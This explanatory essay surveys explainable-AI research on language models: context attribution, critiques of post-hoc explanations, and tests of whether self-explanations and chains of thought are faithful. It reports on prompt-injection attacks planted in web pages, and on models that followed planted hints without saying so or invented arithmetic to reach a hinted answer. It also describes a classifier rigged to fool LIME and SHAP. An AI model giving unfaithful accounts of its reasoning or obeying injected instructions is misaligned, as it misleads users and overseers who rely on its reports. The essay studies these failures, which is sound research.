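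The penalty reduces the number of runs needed because an answer usually depends on few sentences. In theory, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only with the logarithm of the total. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Explaining an answer this way still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same 32 can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

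ContextCite also has trouble with repeated facts. Fitting its simple model to all four versions in the worked example, without the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 2.81. The fitted model predicts a probability of 13% with one sentence and 72% with both, but the true values are 37% and 41%. It makes these errors because a sum of weights cannot represent a case where either sentence is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their method to struggle when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest keeping back a few versions of the context to check the predictions. Repetition matters for chatbots that search the web, since pages often copy one another.

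*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs can guarantee a good approximation of all the leave-one-out scores at once, if the model is stable in a certain sense. This could make the scores practical to compute for long contexts, but an accurate score for A would still be 0.1.

### Closed models and the size of the unit

Companies that sell access to a model often return only the text of its answers. This rules out integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals, and any method that needs the log-probability of a given answer. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, can instead compare the meaning of new answers with that of the original.

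CafGa (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that instead turns the answer back into a label, using a test the user sets, such as whether the answer contains "no". The tool requests ten answers to each altered prompt, counts how many pass, and applies Kernel SHAP to the proportion. Ten answers can only show a probability in steps of 10 percentage points, so small effects are lost in sampling noise. The standard SHAP software allows at least 2,048 altered inputs, which would mean more than 20,000 answers for one explanation. CafGa uses fewer so that users do not wait too long.

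Scoring larger pieces of text takes less computation, but the size of the pieces also affects what the scores mean. A score for a whole page may be too vague to be useful. Single words depend heavily on each other, and ContextCite's scores predicted the effect of removing words less well than the effect of removing sentences. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John.

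MExGen scores sentences first, picks the most important, and then scores the phrases or words inside them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this method to answers from three open models, scores the words in the top sentence, and puts the results into prose. Boyle and colleagues object that the method can miss important words in lower-scoring sentences.

MExGen also limits which units it removes together. One of its methods, L-SHAP, calculates a Shapley-style score for each unit using only that unit and its neighbours. If A and B are on separate retrieved pages, L-SHAP never removes both at once, and each gets a score close to leave-one-out's 0.1. This limit reduces the computation that Shapley values need, but in this case it can also remove their advantage over leave-one-out.

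CafGa lets the user choose which units of text to score. Boyle and colleagues describe a prompt about a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare and a customer who does not eat raw meat. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against the restaurant. Scores for whole sentences identified the relevant ones but did not show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. The user then marked off phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". These phrases got high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity measures how quickly the output changes as the highest-scoring text is removed.

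Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning. The scores support only the weaker conclusion that the answer depended on the right phrases, because they don't show how the model combined those phrases.

### How well the scores predict what the model does

Developers usually test attributions by removing the parts of the input with the highest scores and measuring how much the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They also tested whether the scores could rank the effects of random removals. With only 32 runs per answer, their method, ContextCite, matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity in meaning and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

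MExGen's advantage was less even. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the input, most important parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where a larger area is better. On summaries of short BBC-style news items by the small model DistilBart, MExGen's version of LIME scored 14.7, while PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default for text, scored 10.7. On question answering, the more elaborate MExGen method gained little, scoring 61.2 against 59.4 for PartitionSHAP and 59.9 for leave-one-out.

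These tests measure the effects of removing parts of the input, which is also what the methods are designed to predict. They are good evidence that the scores describe how the model responds to deletions, but a deletion can produce an input unlike anything in its training data.

A more practical test is whether attribution can identify a known cause. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page for a model to read and obey. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and checked whether ContextCite gave them the highest score. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% and 85% of attacks in two sets of about 20 examples each.

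In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained a planted attack. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The researchers found that the model refused to discuss this even without the attack, so ContextCite had identified a cause that readers could not have known from the refusal alone.

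Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried using attribution to catch wrong answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences with the highest attribution scores and asked it whether its own answer followed from them. Its responses separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it had the whole context. This check can expose an answer that misreads its source, but it would pass one that accurately repeats a false source.

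Users' opinions of the scores are weaker evidence. In the CafGa study, four people with machine-learning experience compared explanations of the same outputs. They chose explanations that people had made with CafGa as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

### What the model already knows

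A model may not need the context to answer a question. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a programming question. A retrieved page correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a software library, and the model gives that answer. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the page changes little, so the page gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

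One study tested ContextCite and three other methods by comparing a model with a copy trained further on relevant documents. If a method's scores depended only on what a passage contributes to a correct answer, it should rank the passages the same way for both models. For Llama 3 8B, agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The methods also failed to identify which passages contained material the model had already learned and which were new to it.

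Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the scores are for. If the scores should show what caused the answer, a page that the model did not need should get a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour as unintuitive rather than wrong. But the user cannot tell from a low score whether a page is irrelevant or is correct but was not needed.

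Shapley values do not solve this problem. The calculation can remove sentence B from the context to measure the effect of A alone, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. Suppose the model in the worked example had learned about verapamil in training, so that the answer's log-probability was −1.1 with neither sentence, −1.0 with either and −0.9 with both. Together the sentences would raise it by only 0.2, and each would have a Shapley value of 0.1.

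ChatGPT may have written its original reply about Paxlovid without retrieving any pages. If so, attribution could only score the words of the question, and would probably show that "Paxlovid", "verapamil" and "interact" mattered. It could not show whether the model had learned too little about a new drug or had developed a tendency to say that nobody has reported an interaction.

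## Why can an explanation made after the fact be wrong?

Attribution scores for ChatGPT's reply about Paxlovid would leave a lot out. Cynthia Rudin makes the stronger claim that post-hoc explanations must be false somewhere. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she treats an explanation as a separate, simpler model that should reproduce most of what the original does. If it reproduced everything, nobody would need the original, so an explanation of a model people still need must get some cases wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin thinks that someone who can't tell which cases those are should trust neither the explanation nor the model.

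An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through those correlations.

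Rudin prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting power failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

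### How far Rudin's argument reaches

The argument applies to a simple model that stands in for the whole original, but not to a modest statement about a few answers. Suppose someone replaces "verapamil" in the Paxlovid question with ten other drug names and gets "no interaction" every time. The statement "The model gave the same answer for these ten drugs" is true, even though it leaves out billions of parameters. It becomes risky only when someone extends it to all drugs. LIME is somewhere in between. Its sum of word scores only approximates the model, but a developer can check it on altered inputs that LIME did not use.

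A 10% error rate also matters more to a judge deciding one person's bail than to a developer hunting for bugs, who can follow up ten leads and drop the bad one.

Rudin's remedy is hard to apply to general-purpose language models. Her claim that simple models are about as accurate holds mainly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. A token in a question has no such fixed meaning, and nobody has found a readable set of rules that can answer whatever people type. Atakishiyev and colleagues associate inherent interpretability with small decision trees and linear regression, and treat language models as too complex to explain without secondary methods.

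Some researchers are trying to make language models more readable by training them with most of their parameters set to zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a language model wrote descriptions of what single parameters do, and the researchers scored the descriptions on text it had not seen. The descriptions scored higher for sparse models than for ordinary ones. Sparse models are still less readable than Rudin's three rules, because a person who understands single parameters may still not understand an answer that depends on many of them. The descriptions also have to be tested, since they are themselves post-hoc explanations.

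Instead of changing the model, developers can often change the task so that the answer comes from a source people can check. A hospital that wants to know whether two drugs interact can use a reference checker with an entry for each pair, and use the language model only to find the entry. But people like chatbots partly because they can ask about things nobody has built a checker for. For those questions, any explanation of the model's answer will probably be made after the fact.

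### Explanations that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) damaged image classifiers to see whether explanations of the classifiers' outputs would change. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until no learned weights remained. Two saliency methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps throughout. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should.

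In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess about new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model, produced strikingly similar images. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

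Maps from integrated gradients still looked like the bird after several rounds of damage, because the method multiplies sensitivity by the input, which leaves the image visible in the map. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, almost immediately stopped correlating with those in the original map. A viewer looking only at which areas were bright would have missed this change.

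These results count against only some methods, since plain gradients passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map may still describe the model badly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. Another language model describes what each component responds to, and the description is scored on how well it predicts where the component is active. In many settings, components from models with random weights scored about as well as those from trained models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

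The descriptions of the random models may still be correct. A random network passes on patterns in the text, so one of its components might respond to a single word. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In later layers, components of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. So although a high score is decent evidence that a description fits, it is poor evidence that the description captures something the model learned.

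### Explanations that a developer can rig

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to get a discriminatory classifier past a regulator. Because the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on often look unlike real ones, the researchers could train a detector to tell them apart. Their classifier decided purely by race, or by gender for loan applicants, when an input looked real, and used a harmless feature when it looked altered. In tests on data about defendants, local crime rates and loans, this could make LIME and SHAP produce innocuous explanations of the biased classifier.

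Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator could also compare two complete, realistic loan applications that differ only in gender. If the detector classified both as real, the rigged classifier would treat them differently, which would reveal its bias.

The scores can also be misleading when a chatbot's developers are honest. If the chatbot handles questions with missing words differently from complete ones, the scores will partly reflect that difference.

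### Methods that disagree about the same case

People who use these tools often have several explanations to choose from. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier that sorts news sentences by topic, they compared the 11 words each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, less than a tenth of these words matched when both the word and its rank had to be the same. This is a strict measure, and some methods agreed much more when rank was ignored. For example, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting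 explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong if they are meant to measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values did over the two verapamil sentences. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what baseline the method compares the input with. They want researchers to report these choices along with the scores.

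An explanation made after the fact can be wrong because the method that produced it is biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six attribution methods on classifiers built on BERT, an older kind of language model, using inputs that include artificial sequences of periods and commas. It reports systematic biases, such as a tendency to give high scores to particular words or positions. If a high score comes from the method's bias, a reader who takes it as a fact about the model is mistaken.

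Developers can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods by making agreement part of a model's training objective, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. Users would then have fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods can still both pick out a word that didn't affect the model's answer.

The same explanation method can rank features differently after a developer retrains the model. If two features nearly duplicate each other, one version of the model may rely on the first and an equally accurate version on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each version, stable across versions and always place one feature above the other. Someone asking about the version a hospital uses should give up stability, because the versions rely on different features.

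### Opposite behaviour with the same score

Suppose a bank's model calculates the chance of approval from the length of a loan. An applicant has asked for 50 months and wants to know whether a longer or shorter loan would help. These are two models the bank might be using, with invented numbers:

| Length of loan | Approval under model A | Approval under model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 months (baseline) | 20% | 20% |
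| 30 months | 40% | 80% |
| 50 months (the applicant) | 60% | 60% |
| 60 months | 70% | 50% |

SHAP and integrated gradients are *complete*, meaning their scores add up to the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. The only feature here therefore gets 60 − 20 = 40 points under both models, even though the applicant should ask for a longer loan under A and a shorter one under B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers methods that are complete and *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Linearity extends the loan example to models with many features.

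The proof needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any way the user might want to test within that range, and to bend as needed outside it. Ordinary neural networks are that flexible. Under these assumptions, take any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls". In the worst case, the rule does no better than guessing:

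(share of "rises" models it identifies) + (share of "falls" models it identifies) ≤ 1

A coin flip also gets a total of 1.

Trained models may be nothing like the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did on images.

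The theorem doesn't directly cover a sentence that a tool either keeps or deletes, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values. The practical lesson still applies, since Shapley values alone could not show whether the two verapamil sentences repeated one fact or stated two. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, an applicant who can query the bank's model at 60 months doesn't need an attribution score.

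Attribution can still suggest where to look for the cause of a failure. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. They scored how much each input token pushed the model towards the wrong output token over a correct one. The scores were informative for some failures but not others.

### Can a false explanation still give understanding?

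In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that a post-hoc explanation needs neither perfect fidelity to the original model nor the same algorithm. He is answering what he calls the rationalization objection, that a method like LIME merely rationalises a decision, because its simple model works differently from the original and sometimes predicts something else. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their targets, and philosophers largely agree that people gain real understanding from them. For example, the ideal gas model treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but students still learn from it why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

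This seems to answer Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is a good idealisation. Physicists know which assumptions of the gas model are false and roughly at what pressures the errors become serious, while someone reading a LIME explanation usually has no such information. A good idealisation also leaves out things that make little difference, whereas an explanation of Slack's classifier that leaves out race omits the only thing that mattered. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) also defends idealisation against Rudin, but adds a way to distinguish it from deceptive explanation.

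One might also doubt that the false parts of an explanation contribute any understanding. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was useful because deleting "Posting" did lower the probability of "atheism". Adding up the word scores as if words never interacted made the explanation easier to read, but this didn't help anyone understand the classifier. If that is right, users need tests that show which parts of an explanation they can rely on.

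### Making an explanation testable

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that researchers should hold XAI outputs to the standard of scientific explanations, which includes making them testable. It illustrates the value of explanation with scurvy. The British navy gave its sailors lemons from 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper weakened the effect, and West Indian limes worked less well than Mediterranean lemons. After chemists identified vitamin C, people could explain the failures and make the vitamin cheaply.

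Particle physicists tested what a neural network had learned by changing its training data. Adding a physically meaningful quantity hardly improved the network, which suggested that it had already learned the quantity. Removing the corresponding information ruined its performance. The physicists learned what information the network used, but not how the network used it.

According to Ruhr University Bochum (2022), Mosig's research group bases its explanations in medical imaging and other bioinformatics on falsifiable hypotheses, so that an experiment can show when one is false.

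Researchers could test the guesses about the Paxlovid reply in this way too. If ChatGPT went wrong because it had seen little text about a new drug, it should do better when asked in the same words about verapamil and ritonavir, a much older drug that is an ingredient of Paxlovid. If it simply tends to say that nobody has reported an interaction, it should repeat the mistake. A few dozen such questions might settle which guess is right.

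### Before anyone relies on an explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation has to reflect the processes behind the prediction. Suppose OpenAI told pharmacists that its model's mistakes about drug interactions come from a shortage of text about new drugs. Before relying on this, a pharmacist should want to know that the explanation had passed these checks:

- **It makes a definite claim.** "New" needs a date, and "mistakes" needs a reference to compare the answers with. For attribution scores, the equivalent is to state what the score measures and against which baseline.
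- **It changes when the model changes.** If OpenAI trained a copy of the model on plenty of text about Paxlovid, the mistakes about Paxlovid should become rarer. If they didn't, the explanation would be in trouble.
- **It predicts answers that nobody has seen yet.** The questions should be complete and realistic, like those pharmacists ask, and some should be cases where a rival explanation predicts something different.
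- **Someone independent chose the test questions.** Slack's classifier looked fair because its designers knew what kind of inputs the explanation tools would use.
- **Its failures are on record.** An explanation that holds for heart drugs and fails for antibiotics can still help a pharmacist who knows where it fails.

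## When a model explains its own answer, is the explanation true?

A pharmacist who wants to know why ChatGPT said that Paxlovid and verapamil don't interact can ask it. It might reply that verapamil acts on calcium channels and Paxlovid on a viral enzyme, so neither affects the other. Researchers call a language model's stated reason for its answer a self-explanation. The pharmacist gets it in seconds, needs no other software, and can ask follow-up questions. But the model writes the explanation the same way it writes an answer, and nothing in that process checks the explanation against the calculation that produced the answer.

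### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model can also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Users can get one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without such an instruction.

The order matters because a language model generates each token from the text before it. Let q be the question, a the answer, r a chain of thought, and e an explanation that follows the answer:

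P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

P(a, e | q) = P(a | q) × P(e | q, a)

When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, the answer's probability depends on the reasoning r, so different reasoning can lead to a different answer. When the model explains itself after answering, the answer's probability is P(a | q), so the explanation e cannot have influenced it. The explanation could still describe the cause correctly, just as a driver can truthfully say a minute later why she braked.

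Asking for an explanation along with the question can change the model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites studies in which asking for an explanation made a model's predictions worse. The user then gets an explanation of an answer that the model might not have given if asked only the question.

A chain of thought may also have no effect on the answer. If the question alone makes "no interaction" very probable, the model may give that answer whatever reasoning it writes first.

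### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's account of its own answer is not an explanation of the model. He thinks such an explanation must draw on facts about how the model works, such as its training data, parameters or internal activity, as he says LIME and SHAP do. When a user asks for an explanation of an output, the model is just run again to write a suitable reply. Sarkar argues that if this run has no access to how the model produced the output, the reply cannot report it. He calls the reply an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the output it is meant to explain. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may make the answer more coherent, but he thinks the explanation is still ungrounded.

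His example is a group of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar's argument depends on the "if". In a Transformer, each token of the explanation can draw on numbers the model calculated for the question and the answer, including some that helped produce the answer. The model also uses the same parameters to produce the answer and the explanation. It could therefore have some of the information it needs for a true self-explanation, but experiments are needed to show whether its explanations use that information.

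Sarkar does think exoplanations are useful for prompting people to think critically. He suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The pharmacist could check the argument about calcium channels and viral enzymes, and notice that it leaves out the liver. Sarkar also points out that people often need an explanation of the output rather than the model. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from an AI system wants to know what the formula does, which has little to do with how the system wrote it.

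### Planting a hint

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) explains why self-explanations are hard to test: there is no known true explanation to compare them with. Researchers can get around this by planting a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question once as it stands and once with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

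acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

For the Paxlovid question, the hint might be "A colleague told me these two are fine together."

Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the models then often chose that letter for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong option, the models argued in detail for that option.

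Those models are now old, and developers had not trained them to reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4.

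Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the unfaithful chains of thought in Anthropic's study were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a reliable sign of openness. Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% when the hint was an answer suggested by the user, which matters because ordinary users often include their own guess in a question.

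When a model switches to the hinted option but gives only other reasons for its answer, its stated reasoning has probably left out a cause. A single switch is weaker evidence, though, because many models can answer the same question differently between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore asks researchers to account for this variation instead of relying on single runs. Young used settings that keep randomness low.

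The measured rate of acknowledging a hint also depends on how the responses are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

A high rate doesn't show that the whole explanation is true, because a model can credit the colleague's remark and still misdescribe everything else that went into its answer. The test also stops working once models learn to ignore hints, because they then switch answers too rarely to give researchers much to examine. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

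Researchers can also look for contradictions, which doesn't require planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks at cases where a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether Paxlovid is newer than verapamil, then yes again when asked whether verapamil is newer than Paxlovid, with a different argument each time. Each argument may look fine on its own, but something other than the dates probably led to both answers. The study found that reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

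### Editing the reasoning

If a chain of thought produces the answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the result that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

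Suppose a model's chain of thought for √144 includes the step "144 = 12 × 12". If a researcher deletes the step and the model still answers 12, the answer did not need that step, but the model may have used it when it was there and fallen back on a memorised answer when it was missing. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found such redundant routes in language models. Leave-one-out attribution has the same problem when two sentences state the same fact.

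Editing a model's reasoning can also change its answer for the wrong reason, because the edited text may be unlike the model's training data. Deleting words from an input can cause the same problem.

Even when the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose the colleague's remark makes the model write an argument that the drugs act on different targets, and that argument leads it to answer "no interaction". Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning passes the editing test, but a reader would not learn about the remark. Researchers need to plant hints as well as edit the reasoning to catch this kind of omission.

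A chain of thought may improve answers partly because the extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which processing meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, before answering helped models solve problems they had previously failed. If an ordinary chain of thought helps partly in this way, a better answer is poor evidence that the model followed the written steps.

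### What Barez and colleagues conclude

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. They say a chain of thought is faithful only if its reasoning is correct, the answer depends on its steps, and it includes all the relevant causes.

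The requirement to reason correctly blurs Camburu's distinction between a faithful description and a sound argument. If a model wrote "I chose B because the earlier answers were all B", the explanation could be faithful even though the reasoning is bad.

Examples support the other two requirements well. In one, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without noting the mistake. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 differed from what researchers found in its internal computation.

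Barez and colleagues suspect that the design of Transformers is part of the cause. Many parts of the model work on a problem at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of steps, so it can record at most some of what happened. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models, and that an incomplete chain of thought can still give enough insight for a particular task. They recommend using chains of thought to communicate but testing them before treating them as explanations.

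Some people hold that an unfaithful explanation can be good enough. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient by matching similar cases in its training data, then justifies the diagnosis with a textbook argument. A doctor can check that argument and may then accept the diagnosis for good reasons, even though the model didn't use them. But she should not use the argument to predict how the model will diagnose the next patient.

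### Removing the words the model names

A self-explanation can be as short as one word. Suppose a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative and names "hate" as the decisive word. Researchers replace "hate" with a marker for a missing word and ask the model to classify the sentence again in a new session. If the answer changes, they count the explanation as faithful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks like this and found that the results depended heavily on the model and dataset. It adds that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations more just because this test cannot be applied to them.

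*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested Tulu-2 7B, a fairly small model based on Llama 2. The model labelled short messages as positive or negative and named one word to explain each label. In a sample of 1,000, removing that word changed the label only 12.4% of the time, which at first looks like a very poor score.

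The model's score of 12.4% is poor, but even a perfect explanation would have scored far below 100%. The researchers also used leave-one-out scores to find the most influential word in each message, and removing that word changed the label in only 34.2% of cases, which is the fair comparison for the model's score. Hardly any other choice of a single word could do better, because with just two labels, the word whose removal lowers the label's probability most is also the one most likely to push it below one half. In the remaining cases, presumably several words in the message supported the same label, or the missing-word marker left enough context for the label to stay the same.

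Explanations that list more words have an unfair advantage in this test, because removing most of a message will probably change its label even if the model picked the words at random. Doi and colleagues therefore compared explanations that listed the same number of words.

### Predicting what the model does next

The pharmacist can also test ChatGPT's explanation by asking about another pair of drugs. Its explanation was that drugs that act on different targets don't interact. If ChatGPT follows that rule, it should also answer that ritonavir doesn't interact with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that acts on a different target. The two do interact, because ritonavir blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. If ChatGPT warns her about this pair, it doesn't consistently follow the rule it gave for its first answer.

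Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure of how much explanations help someone predict a model's answers. They gave a model a short description, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its yes-or-no answer and its explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

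normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. Their accuracy rises by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The cases came from real datasets, and the two in each pair usually differed in at most two features. On average, every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models answered inconsistently. For example, even someone who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

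These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A model may fail to mention a planted hint and still correctly describe how it weighs age and chest pain when there is no hint. Mayne and colleagues deliberately chose ordinary cases, and they say it is still unknown how well their results apply where a model has a reason to misreport.

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is sensible advice about heart disease, not because it draws on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another's.

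So an outside model that saw only the question and the answer could provide about nine tenths of the benefit. The self-explanations may still be true, since two models that weigh symptoms in the same way could truthfully give the same reasons. The remaining advantage of self-explanation is small, but it counts against Sarkar's view that self-explanations involve no special access to the model. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of thought that they could copy from.

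Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to predict the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

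Explanations of such moral dilemmas helped least, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 42.8% for a diabetes dataset. So even if a model's explanations have been reliable on one subject, readers can't assume they will be on another. Mayne and colleagues warn that average results may not be enough for safety-critical uses, where a single misleading explanation can do harm.

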